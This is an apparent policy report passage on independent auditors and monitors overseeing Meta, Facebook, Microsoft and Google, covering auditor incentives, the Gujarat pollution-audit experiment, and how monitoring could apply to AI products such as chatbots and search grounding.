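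When Meta replaces a safety feature, it can be hard to tell whether the new one is better. The company has promised to maintain, review and improve its existing protections against harmful content for teenagers, and no one would want to stop it from installing a better filter. Suppose the auditor runs the old and new filters on 1,000 harmful posts, of which 900 are bullying and 100 encourage self-harm.

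| | Bullying posts blocked | Self-harm posts blocked | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 840 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 930 |
| New filter | 870 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 940 |

The new filter blocks more posts overall but lets through three times as many of the most dangerous ones. Whether this counts as an improvement again depends on the standard, which the work plan should settle by defining the categories before Meta proposes a replacement. The auditor also has to test the old filter before Meta switches it off, because after that a comparison may depend entirely on the company's own records.

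New Mexico bars Meta from weakening Teen Accounts without permission, so Meta has to argue for a change before making it. This is a stronger safeguard than the settlement's auditor, who reports once a year and may not assess a replacement until teenagers have used it for months.

California also mentions a target requiring Meta to respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The auditor can recalculate this percentage from the times in Meta's records. But if an automatic "thank you for your report" sent within seconds counts as a response, the percentage shows very little about how Meta handles reports. The auditor would need to check what Meta did about a sample of them.

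### Eighteen months before a correction

Each of the auditor's reporting periods lasts 12 months. Three 30-day steps follow, in which the auditor's findings move from draft to final form and then towards a corrective plan. Meta then has up to 90 days to begin the correction. The hypothetical dates below show how this schedule could apply to a fault that appears on the first day of a period.

| Date | What has happened |
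|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | An update stops the age model from recognising many 13-year-olds |
| 31 December 2027 | The reporting period ends |
| 30 March 2028 | The three 30-day steps are complete |
| 28 June 2028 | The last day for Meta to begin the correction |

That is almost 18 months, and a girl who was 13 when the fault appeared could be 15 before Meta had to start fixing it. Meta might well act sooner, since it sees the auditor's findings before the deadline and a known fault that harms children is embarrassing. The auditor can also report early, but only on faults it has already found, so the protection depends on how often it tests. If the work plan called for a short test of the age model every month and after every major update, the auditor could have told the states about this fault in January 2027.

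On paper, New Mexico's timetable is faster. Meta's report of 30 June 2027 would cover a fault from the previous January, a year before the settlement's deadline for starting a correction. But Meta would have to notice and disclose the fault itself, because no outsider would have a duty to look for it.

If the auditor identifies a breach in a final report, Meta has to produce a corrective plan, backed by a court order that a judge can enforce. The auditor's recommendations are non-binding, like Relman's at Upstart. For example, "The night block fails on older phones" describes a breach, whereas "Meta should retrain its age model every quarter" is only advice, even if the auditor believes that the model will soon fail without retraining.

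The settlement also presumes in some circumstances that Meta has complied. This matters most when the evidence is thin, because a state that can't prove a violation loses. A state that suspects a problem with account matching could hardly prove it from outside, so it would depend on the auditor having tested the right thing. The public will have even less evidence, since it receives only summaries of the reports.

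The settlement forbids Meta to make false or deceptive claims about its safety features, but the auditor does not check whether the company complies with this part. Deception was central to the states' lawsuit, as it was to New Mexico's. Suppose Meta advertises that its technology "keeps under-13s off Instagram", while the auditor knows that the model misses one in five of them. The auditor would be better placed than anyone else outside Meta to see the contradiction, but the attorneys general would be responsible for pointing it out. They receive the auditor's findings and can compare them with the advertisements if they have enough staff time.

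### Ten years of duties and five reports

The auditor's term ends after five annual reports, or about five years, but some of Meta's obligations last ten years. For the rest of that time, the states will have to rely on their own investigations and on whatever Meta tells them. New Mexico is in nearly that position from the start.

The imbalance could grow if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms. The two-hour limit currently lasts for five years, about as long as the auditor's term. If the other companies accept, the limit would fall to one hour, the night block would run from 10pm to 7am, and both would last for ten years. The strictest version of the settlement would therefore run for about five years without an auditor. By the final years, Meta will probably have replaced the age model that the auditor examined. The states could have reduced this problem at no extra cost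 by spreading the five reports over ten years, annually at first and then less often, although longer gaps would have delayed corrections.

New Mexico is not among the states that settled, so the auditor will not report to its attorney general, but the public summaries may still help him. Before the second trial, Meta's lawyers told the New Mexico court that building separate apps for the state's residents made no economic or engineering sense. If Meta uses the same age model and notification controls everywhere, a fault the auditor finds elsewhere probably exists in New Mexico too, and Torrez could check whether Meta mentions it in its own reports.

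## Facebook's privacy assessors and an experiment on how auditors are paid

Meta proposed the reviewer for its housing ads and will help to select the auditor for its teenage users. It had already worked with outside assessors for years under a privacy order that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2012, when the company was still called Facebook. The order dealt with personal data rather than an AI model, but it shows what can go wrong when a company hires the firm that checks it. Facebook's assessor reported that the company's privacy controls were effective for a period in which executives had learned of a serious misuse of users' data.

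The FTC had alleged that Facebook let users restrict who saw their information but still passed that information to the developers of outside apps. Under the settlement, according to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, Facebook had to obtain users' express consent before sharing data beyond their privacy settings, maintain a comprehensive privacy programme and have independent outsiders assess that programme every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to carry out the assessments.

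### Nine assertions and 61 controls

Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the Commission, read the redacted reports on Google and Facebook and found them "woefully inadequate". Commission officials had expected thorough reviews, and Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, recalls that the head of the consumer protection bureau predicted that auditors would make sure companies kept the promises in their privacy policies.

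Much of her criticism concerns the word "assessment", which the orders did not define well. Google and Facebook chose a type called an attestation, in which the company's managers list assertions about their privacy programme and the controls (policies and procedures) meant to make each one true. The assessor then tests whether the controls exist and operate. In a letter to the Commission, Facebook (2015) described a programme of nine assertions supported by 61 controls.

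Suppose one control requires an employee to complete a privacy form before an outside app gets access to users' data. The assessor picks 40 apps, asks for their forms and receives all 40. The assessor can truthfully report that the control worked every time. Some of the 40 developers may have sold the data afterwards, but the test would not reveal it, because the managers listed no control for what happens after approval.

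So PwC relied on Facebook's managers mainly for the choice of what to test, and did not simply take their word that the controls worked. The order required the assessor to explain why the controls suited a company of Facebook's size and complexity. In the passage Gray quotes, PwC answered that Facebook's management had developed the criteria based on the company's size and complexity. Gray cites a security expert who compared this kind of certification to watching a high-jumper clear a bar of his own design.

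She also doubted that the tests were demanding. In auditors' language, an "inquiry" can be an interview in which an employee repeats the assertion, and a "test" can be a check that the company has posted a privacy policy. In another of her examples, a stricter auditor would try to set a weak password rather than just read the company's rule requiring strong ones. Heavy redactions make it hard to tell how often PwC did anything similar.

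PwC put in a lot of work, according to its client. Facebook (2013) told the Commission that the first assessment took 15 weeks at Facebook's headquarters and more than 65 meetings, and that it identified controls that could be improved. PwC could also argue that the order required only generally accepted professional procedures. The accountants' professional body had published detailed privacy principles, but Gray concedes that an assessor could ignore them and still meet that requirement.

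In 2015 the Commission's own staff wrote that PwC's report did not show whether and how Facebook had addressed the effect of its acquisitions on its privacy programme, according to emails obtained and published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group (EPIC 2018). PwC replied that the order covered Facebook's own programme, so the assessment excluded acquired companies that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. This reading of the order is defensible, but it left a large gap in what anyone was checking.

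The correspondence also shows that PwC was working for Facebook, which it called "our client". The Commission had sent its questions to Facebook, so PwC addressed its answers to Facebook, which forwarded them. PwC offered to speak to the Commission's staff directly if needed. When the staff asked about acquisitions again in 2017, PwC wrote Facebook a short letter confirming that it had read the company's reply and that the reply matched the controls it had tested.

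### A clean report for the Cambridge Analytica years

In 2014 an app called "thisisyourdigitallife" collected data on millions of Facebook users. Its developer sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign. CBS News, citing testimony by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, reported that Facebook's executives learned of this in December 2015. PwC's next assessment covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). That period includes the discovery but not the collection.

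PwC concluded in April 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls had been effective enough throughout those two years to give "reasonable assurance" that users' information was private. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes the opinion, which was "based upon" the programme set out in management's assertion. PwC declined to comment when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, according to *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period*, a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

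It is unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the transfer. If it had not, PwC would have had to find the incident itself, and a sample of completed forms was unlikely to reveal it. If it had, PwC might still have reasoned that an old incident did not make the current controls ineffective, because the data had left before the period began and Facebook had since stopped apps from collecting data in this way. PwC need not have lied in either case. Gray observes that the Commission's privacy cases usually arise from something a company overlooked or did not adequately disclose, and an assessor who works from the company's own list will rarely find such problems.

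But Facebook's response to the discovery did fall within the period, and PwC could have examined it. In its next assessment, sent to Facebook in June 2019, PwC concluded that Facebook had no adequate procedure for detecting, handling and reporting all privacy incidents, such as misuse of data by third parties. It also criticised how Facebook authorised app developers, trained its staff and vetted new products, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. PwC could not complete the work, but said it would have found the controls insufficiently effective overall.

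PwC had reversed its conclusion while working for the same client under the same order. Facebook's controls may have deteriorated between the two reports. The more obvious difference is that the Commission and Congress were now investigating Facebook, so a second clean report would probably have damaged PwC's reputation. The two reports don't show which explanation is right, but they suggest that an assessor's incentives depend on how likely someone else is to check its conclusions, as well as on who pays it.

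A lenient assessment can also be worse than none, because the company can use it as a defence. Gray cites the Commission's case against LifeLock, an identity protection company, in which a dissenting commissioner argued that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved.

### What the 2020 order changed

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020 and runs for 20 years. Under this order the Commission can both approve and remove the assessor. The 2012 order had already let a Commission official veto Facebook's choice, but that had not prevented the clean report of 2017. A bigger change is that the assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what managers assert. It must also identify gaps and weaknesses in the programme.

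An independent committee of the board also monitors Facebook's privacy practices, and Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance every quarter (Swift, 2021, *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*). Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before introducing it. It must also report incidents that compromise the data of 500 or more users, so the Commission no longer has to rely on an assessor to discover incidents like Cambridge Analytica.

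Facebook proposed the consulting firm Protiviti as its new assessor, and the Commission's staff and the Justice Department approved it. Protiviti's first report covered the six months to 22 April 2021. The firm said it had not relied on management's assertions, and it based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, rather than on a list written by Facebook. It concluded that the foundations of an effective programme were in place but that "substantial additional work" was necessary.

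Facebook and the Commission drew different conclusions from this report. In its covering letter, Facebook (2021) told the Commission that the report confirmed the order had been a "watershed moment" for the company. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021), its privacy chief, told the public that the agreement had already improved virtually every aspect of Facebook's approach. The Commission's staff thought the most serious gaps, and the sheer number of them, posed substantial risks to the public. The Commission devoted more than 1,000 numbered paragraphs of its preliminary findings to the gaps. Some of them concerned outside developers, the area that had led to the earlier case.

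Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because the public version omits most of the details. Swift attributes this to a 2019 Supreme Court decision, under which the Commission must accept Facebook's claims of confidentiality unless it can prove that the company does not treat the information as confidential. If a monitor's findings should be public, the order therefore needs to require their publication and preferably list the figures to be released.

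Protiviti's relationship with Facebook was still much like PwC's. Protiviti (2021) addressed its report to Facebook's privacy chief, with a copy to the board committee, and Facebook forwarded it to the Commission. Yet Protiviti was far more critical than PwC had been in 2017. Better rules on evidence may therefore help even if the company still selects and pays the assessor. The comparison is weak, though, because Protiviti was examining a programme only six months old. Facebook had itself predicted that the programme would need more work, so Protiviti risked little by agreeing.

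### A proposed veto and a dispute about who may impose it

In May 2023 the Commission voted 3–0 to begin changing the order again (FTC, 2023). It relied on Protiviti's findings and on two faults it had found in Facebook's products. Facebook had announced in April 2018 that an app would lose access to a user's data if the user had not opened it for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving data until June 2020. Coding errors in Messenger Kids, a messaging service for children under 13, also let children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved.

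A practical test could have found either fault. A tester could have installed an app, left it unused for 91 days and checked whether data still reached the developer. To test the group chat, the tester would have needed only two children's test accounts with different lists of approved contacts. An assessor who checked only that Facebook had adopted the 90-day rule and the parental approval rule would have found both in place.

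Under the Commission's main proposal for oversight, Meta could not release any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied and had no material gaps or weaknesses. Protiviti could not have given that confirmation in 2021. An assessor with this power could hold up every release, and a single sentence in its report could be worth billions of dollars to the company that had hired it. The Commission's summary of the proposals nevertheless mentions no change in who selects or pays the assessor. (Another proposal would bar Meta from using data about under-18s to enrich its models and algorithms, while the Commission's deletion orders deal with models that companies have already built.)

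Meta (2024) responded that it had addressed all the 2021 findings and that the next assessment, in 2023, affirmed the programme's design. It also argued that the FTC had no authority to rewrite the settlement. The FTC rejected that argument in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025). Meta had also taken the question to court, where the judge who approved the 2020 settlement ruled that he had not kept jurisdiction over the privacy order attached to it. In May 2025 an appeals court disagreed and revived Meta's challenge, as MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reported.

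In April 2026, the government asked the judge to let the Commission proceed, arguing that Meta had settled knowing that the law allowed the agency to modify its own orders (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026)). At a hearing on 12 November 2026, Meta's lawyer maintained that only the court could modify the order, according to *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The proposals have been in dispute for more than three years and are still not binding. Much of the delay is over who may change the assessor's powers if they prove too weak, which the settlement could have specified in a sentence.

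Meta's 2026 settlement with the states over teenage users includes about $459 million for outstanding claims tied to Cambridge Analytica, Hunton reports. The $25 billion privacy penalty against Meta in New Mexico was partly for what the company told the public after the scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

### Testing a different way to pay auditors

Gray suggested in 2018 that the Commission should hire and direct the assessors itself and make the companies pay. A law restricts agencies from using money that Congress has not given them, but Gray argued that it does not apply when an order makes a company fund work that prevents further violations. The Commission had already taken some of this control in a settlement with Herbalife, a multi-level marketing company. The auditor needed the Commission's advance approval for his work plan and budget, and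 the Commission could dismiss him.

The best evidence on whether such a reform works comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the private auditors who measure industrial pollution there. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported that a plant was over the limit could expect to lose the job the following year.

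The sample was 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one, so that any later difference between the groups would probably be due to the reform.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Source of payment | The plant | A central pool |
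| Fee | Agreed between plant and auditor | A flat rate, set in advance to cover the measurements and a modest profit |
| Checks on accuracy | None built in | An independent technical agency revisited plants and repeated a random sample of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

The flat fee matters because sampling a chimney costs money. If plants can choose the cheapest auditor, the price of an audit may fall below the cost of taking the readings, which gives the auditor a reason to invent them.

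The ordinary system was largely corrupt. Auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit, while repeat measurements put the share at 59 per cent.

Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, on a combined measure of several air and water pollutants. If plants emitted 200 units of a pollutant on average, with a standard deviation of 100, that reduction would lower the average to 179. The reduction was modest, but the researchers had changed only the auditing and left the pollution limits as they were. The most likely explanation is that plants cut their emissions because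 they expected the regulator to find out how much they really emitted.

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not which parts were necessary. Every plant in the reformed group got all of the first year's changes at once: random assignment of auditors, central payment, the flat fee and the repeat measurements. The bonus was added a year later, but comparing the two years can't isolate its effect, because auditors had also had a year to learn how often the agency caught false readings. Testing every combination of just four parts (assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and the bonus) would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, probably too few plants per group to detect modest effects. Some combinations would also make no sense, since nobody can pay a bonus for accuracy without checking it.

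### How much of this would work for AI

Meta's assessors had the same basic conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, because both had to consider whether the client would hire them again. An order can weaken that pressure without setting up a government audit office. The company could pay a fixed sum to the court at the start, and the court could choose the monitor and release the money as the work was done. Under the settlement with RealPage, the Justice Department can choose the monitor without the company's agreement, but the company still pays the monitor's bills directly.

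Random assignment is harder to copy because Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to share among them, while an AI order usually concerns one company, and few firms can test a large model. Some of these firms already work for the company or would like to. If only two candidates remain after a court rules out everyone with a conflict, choosing between them at random adds little independence. A monitor may also need months to learn how a system works, so replacing the monitor every year would waste much of what the company had paid for.

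With so few firms, a single long term might be better. A monitor who serves five years and cannot be reappointed does not have to worry about renewal. The order could also bar the firm from taking other work from the company during the term and for some years afterwards, so that the hope of such work does not influence its monitoring. Even fewer firms would then be willing to serve, so the fee would have to make up for the lost business.

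Repeat measurements are the most promising part of the experiment to borrow, and they do not require a large pool of firms. A university team that could not run a whole monitorship could still repeat one test in ten. The outside researchers' paired tests of Meta's housing-ad system were in effect unofficial repeat measurements. Repeat tests would also guard against a weakness of flat fees, which let a monitor increase its profit by doing less work.

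Chatbots' replies vary randomly, which complicates repeat tests. Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 2 per cent of conversations. If a monitor and a second tester each honestly test 500 conversations, each would expect about 10 failures, but one could easily find 7 and the other 13. A bonus for matching the second result would then partly reward luck. The second tester could instead check the monitor's saved conversations to confirm that the monitor ran the tests and counted the failures correctly. The company would also have to preserve the version of the model that the monitor tested, because an update before the second check could make an accurate report look false.

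Gujarat's auditors knew what to measure because the government had set a limit for each pollutant, and the reform gave them a reason to report their readings honestly. PwC instead tested controls that Facebook had written. Even if the Commission had picked PwC by lot and paid it from a central pool, PwC could have tested every control honestly and still missed what happened to users' data after the data left Facebook. Independent selection and payment would have helped only if someone other than Facebook had also decided what PwC should test.

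## Technical committees at Microsoft and Google

From 2002 to 2011, a technical committee with its own engineers examined whether Microsoft was obeying an antitrust judgment. The committee did not have to accept Microsoft's list of what to test, and it devised many of the tests itself. A judge of the same court has now ordered a similar committee for Google, in a case whose remedies extend to generative AI.

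### An office near Microsoft

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting the monopoly of Windows, its operating system for personal computers, partly by obstructing rival web browsers. The judgment of November 2002 restricted Microsoft's contracts with computer makers and required it to share technical information with other software companies, but did not break up the company. The court appointed three experts in software design and programming, recommended by the plaintiffs, to check compliance. Microsoft paid for the experts and for the staff and consultants they reasonably needed.

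*Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's committee worked. The report comes from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. By 2006 the committee and its staff had grown to 40 people, with offices near Microsoft's in Bellevue, Washington, and Palo Alto, California. They could interview employees and managers, read source code and install monitoring software in data centres. They also built tools to test Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before release, when Microsoft could still correct a fault cheaply. RealPage, by comparison, will have a single monitor, who can hire experts.

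The committee could not punish Microsoft itself, but it reported to the plaintiffs, who could ask the judge to hold the company in contempt. It also met regularly with the judge. Its members could not comment publicly, so outsiders had to rely on the status reports that the parties filed with the court every three months, and later every six.

### From a general duty to a seven-day deadline

Much of the work concerned one duty in the judgment, which required Microsoft to disclose the protocols, or rules for exchanging messages, that Windows computers use with Microsoft's own servers. If an office with Windows computers buys a competitor's server to store files and check passwords, that server has to follow the same protocols. The court knew far less than Microsoft about the software, so it could state the duty only in general terms.

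The committee made the duty measurable by recording each fault in the documentation as a "technical documentation issue" and giving it a priority. By October 2005 Microsoft had seven days to deal with a high-priority issue and 17 days for a medium-priority one.

A project called Troika, which began that year, compared the documentation with real traffic between Windows computers and servers to find faults. It used parsers, programs that divide a message into its parts according to a written description. If a user's identity number is four bytes long in the documentation but eight in a recorded message, the parser misreads everything after it. The committee can then show Microsoft the specific mismatch without having to argue about whether the documentation is "adequate" in general.

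The reviews turned up thousands of issues. Microsoft had never systematically documented the technology, and some of the engineers who understood it had left. The committee had to reverse engineer parts of it and sometimes wrote the documentation itself, which Microsoft sometimes adopted without change. This sped up the work, but it also made the committee partly responsible for documentation it was supposed to check. Microsoft's own documentation team grew from 10 people to 800 by late 2008, partly because of similar demands from the European Union.

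Arnao and colleagues report that the deadlines helped close hundreds of issues. But the deadlines measured speed better than quality, since Microsoft could meet a seven-day deadline with an incorrect fix. The number of open issues was also ambiguous, because a rise from 1,000 to 1,400 could mean worse documentation or more thorough testing. A more direct measure of quality would be whether an engineer at another company could build a working server from the documentation alone.

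Microsoft had expected the documentation to take nine months. It took years, and the company admitted to the judge that it had drastically underestimated the task. In 2006 the two sides agreed to extend the documentation duty from November 2007 to November 2009, with the possibility of three more years. In January 2008 the judge extended most of the other provisions to the same date, despite Microsoft's opposition. She reasoned that the provisions had to work together and that competitors still lacked usable documentation. The decree ended in May 2011.

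### What the Microsoft remedy changed

Competitors got usable documentation only after the market had shifted. Netscape, whose browser was central to the case, had lost most of its users before the judgment. When the decree ended, Windows still ran on roughly nine in ten personal computers. Critics of the remedy conclude that it came too late and changed little.

Its defenders reply that the judgment was supposed to give competitors a fair chance, not to guarantee that Microsoft would lose customers. They also point out that Firefox, Chrome and Google's search engine all grew on Windows computers while Microsoft was under supervision. Nobody can establish how much the decree contributed to their growth, because nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done without it.

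Arnao and colleagues call the remedy's implementation successful, which is a more modest claim than saying it restored competition. They also rely partly on accounts by people who worked on the remedy and have reason to think well of it.

### Five experts for Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised internet search through contracts that paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $20 billion a year to make it the default search engine. He later refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. His final judgment of December 2025 instead requires Google to help its competitors.

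Google must share data from its search index (the catalogue of web pages behind its results) and records of what users search for and click on. It must also syndicate its search results and text ads, so that competitors can license them and show them in their own services. According to *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work Even If Company Stays* (Sharma, 2026), a competitor may use syndicated results for up to 40 per cent of its queries in the first year. That limit then falls at a rate the technical committee helps to set.

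The committee also advises on which companies qualify for this help, how they must protect the data, how often Google must supply it and what the licences should contain. It must then check that the sharing works, investigate complaints and report to the plaintiffs every three months for three years and every six months after that. Someone must also decide how to measure the 40 per cent limit, for example whether to count every query for which a competitor requests Google's results or only those for which it displays them.

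Mehta approved the first three members in January 2026, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). The Justice Department chose Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive, who chairs the committee. A group of states chose Gerry Campbell, formerly of AOL, and Google chose John Abowd, an economist at Cornell University. Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* reports that these three selected Dirk Bergemann, a Yale economist who studies online markets, and CJ Saretto, chief technology officer of the legal services company Axiom. Members cannot have worked for Google or its rivals within a set period, according to PYMNTS. Savage and Saretto both used to work for Microsoft, which owns the rival search engine Bing, but Saretto left in 2015 and Google did not oppose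 either appointment.

Google pays for the committee, which has access to its source code, algorithms, data and staff. PYMNTS reported that the plaintiffs wanted members to work full-time for salaries comparable to senior Silicon Valley executives' and that Google disputed both the workload and the pay. High pay may be necessary to attract people who could earn as much at a technology company, but it also gives members a reason to want the work to continue.

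### Search results for AI companies

Mehta's restrictions on Google's default contracts also cover generative AI products. *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google* (May, 2025) reports that he rejected Google's proposal for looser terms on these products. AI companies may also qualify for Google's data, and Mediafax's *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor*, which draws on Reuters, names OpenAI as a possible recipient.

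Google does not have to hand over its algorithms or trained models, and competitors may not use syndicated content to train large language models, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. The committee therefore has to check on the competitors that receive this content as well as Google. Like RealPage's monitor, it would need training records to do this.

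A related problem is grounding, in which a company gives a language model search results to base its answer on. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the committee told Mehta that AI companies could receive syndicated results while grounding was blocked. For instance, a chatbot might display Google's links beside an answer that the model wrote without reading them. The committee could check this by inserting a made-up detail, such as a false opening time for a museum, into the results sent to a test account. If the detail appeared in the chatbot's answer, the model had probably read the results.

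### Formal compliance in Europe

Arnao and colleagues argue that Google has often complied with European competition orders in ways that did little for its rivals. After the European Commission's 2018 decision on Android, Google's phone software, Google introduced a screen on which users could choose a search engine. Rival search engines had to bid at auction for a place on it, and the winners paid each time a user installed their product. The invented figures below show why the auction favoured search engines that few people wanted.

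| | Popular search engine | Obscure search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Users who choose it, out of 1,000 who see it | 100 | 10 |
| Income from each user gained | €4 | €12 |
| Highest affordable bid per installation | €4 | €12 |
| Total income from being shown to 1,000 users | €400 | €120 |

The obscure company wins the auction, even though ten times as many users would have chosen its popular rival. If companies had paid for each appearance on the screen, the popular one could have bid more. Google changed the design two years later, under threat of non-compliance proceedings. An inspector who checked only whether phones displayed a choice of search engines would have passed both designs.

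The Commission also found that Google had favoured its own price-comparison service in search results. It let Google propose the remedy, which again used an auction, and traffic to competing services continued to fall. Shoppers may have had other reasons to go elsewhere, so the fall doesn't prove that the remedy failed, but it gave the Commission good reason to check more than whether rivals could bid.

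The data Google shares under the EU's Digital Markets Act are a closer parallel to the American order. Arnao and colleagues write that competitors have not found the data useful, citing DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine. Google designed the privacy protections itself, and such protections can remove much of a dataset's value. Suppose users make a million searches, of which 600,000 use 2,000 common queries and 400,000 use 380,000 rare ones. Removing the rare queries keeps 60 per cent of the searches but discards more than 99 per cent of the distinct queries. Small search engines need the rare queries most because they have the least experience with them. But Google's privacy concern is real, because rare queries can identify people, for example when someone searches for a neighbour's name and an illness.

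France's competition authority fined Google €250 million in 2024 for breaking commitments it had made in a dispute with news publishers. Among other things, Google had not cooperated properly with the trustee monitoring the commitments.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

Arnao and colleagues want Google's committee to detect such problems before competitors have to complain. They recommend an annual budget that the committee can spend flexibly, because an investigation could stall if each new expert needed separate approval. This would protect the committee from a company or government department that wanted to withhold its funding, though someone would still have to check that the spending was reasonable.

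They also propose that Google's compliance officer report every 60 or 90 days on matters such as how long each competitor waited for access, how many queries the shared data left out, and how quickly syndicated results arrived. The figures should compare similar searches. Suppose Google takes 200 milliseconds to answer a search for a particular website and 300 for a shopping search, averaging 250 because it gets equal numbers of each. A competitor receives syndicated results for these searches in 200 and 360 milliseconds, but only a quarter of its searches are for shopping, so its average is 240. The competitor's service looks faster overall, even though its shopping results, which usually attract the most valuable ads, take 20 per cent longer to arrive.

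Arnao and colleagues want the committee to test each privacy method, price structure or technical connection with the companies that would use it before Google introduces it. A trial of the Android auction with a few search engines might have revealed the problem before any phone displayed the choice screen. Expert approval does not always end a dispute. A separate committee oversees changes to Google's app store after a case brought by the games company Epic. It accepted Google's plan to put rival app stores on a different page from the store's search results, but Epic has asked the judge to reconsider, according to MLex's *Google, Epic raise app store antitrust compliance dispute with US judge* (2026).

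Arnao and colleagues propose a standard complaint form, protection against retaliation for complainants, and a presumption that a dispute over daily operations is a problem if it lasts more than 30 days. If Google caused serious delays, the committee could recommend daily penalties or an extension of the remedy. They would also require Google to show that it was complying, so that a competitor would not have to prove a breach using data that only Google held.

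They also recommend tracking market outcomes, such as how many queries each company receives, the payments for default positions, and whether approved competitors actually use the data. These figures would help with an effect review but need careful interpretation. Google could lose searches because people prefer chatbots, even if the shared data helped nobody. It could also keep its lead after the remedy had given competitors a real opportunity, and Sharma argues that the remedy can succeed even if Google remains the leader.

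Employees of DuckDuckGo and the search advertising company adMarketplace contributed to the report, and both companies could benefit from these proposals. This matters most for the commercial recommendations, such as limiting the price of user data to the cost of supplying it. Google charges between $14 and $35 per 1,000 queries for search results used in grounding, which the report calls prohibitively expensive for competitors. At those rates, 300 million queries would cost between $4.2 million and $10.5 million. Whether that is too much depends on what a competitor earns from each query, which the report does not estimate. The case for testing a system before release depends less on the contributors' interests, because Google or anyone else can repeat the tests.

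### Google's objections

Google (2025) asked Mehta to reject the plaintiffs' proposals for the committee and for compliance. It objected that their plan for sharing user data would give the plaintiffs unilateral control over privacy and security safeguards. Google has also told the court that the plaintiffs want unreasonable measures that go beyond the remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

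Mehta has described the committee as an "instrument" to help the Justice Department enforce the remedies, Courthouse News reported. He did not want to referee minor conflicts but was willing to hear significant objections. Under the judgment, Google can ask him to review any recommendation about what the order means or requires. This partly addresses the New Mexico judge's concern about monitors who set standards, because Google's committee makes recommendations and the company can take objections to a judge before those recommendations become binding.

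Google cannot easily challenge a recommendation from the technical committee without seeing the evidence behind it. Competitors that apply for data have to give the committee confidential business plans, and the Justice Department wanted Google to see only what appeared in the committee's final recommendations, with limited exceptions. Google argued that this would deny it due process. A DuckDuckGo executive replied that giving Google a "seat at the table" would expose his company's plans. Both concerns are reasonable. One compromise would be to let Google's outside lawyers read the evidence if they agreed not to share it with the company.

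In June 2026 Mehta said that Google deserved more information about the committee (May, *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee "battle royale"*, 2026). The next month the plaintiffs proposed that nobody should be able to force the committee's staff to testify, and Google responded with edits (Justice Department and Google, *Joint Status Report*, 2026). Staff may write more candidly if they don't expect cross-examination, but Google would have fewer ways to expose mistakes in their work.

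### A committee at work on a remedy that has not started

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it won its position fairly, and a victory for Google would cancel the data-sharing order. The plaintiffs want stronger remedies, including an end to Google's sharing of search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

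In January 2026 Google asked Mehta to suspend the sharing and syndication duties during the appeal, but not the preparations for them. It argued that it could never recover trade secrets once competitors had them, according to PC Gamer's *'People use Google because they want to, not because they’re forced to'*. Mehta refused in May because sharing was still months away, so Google faced no immediate harm. The plaintiffs must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension.

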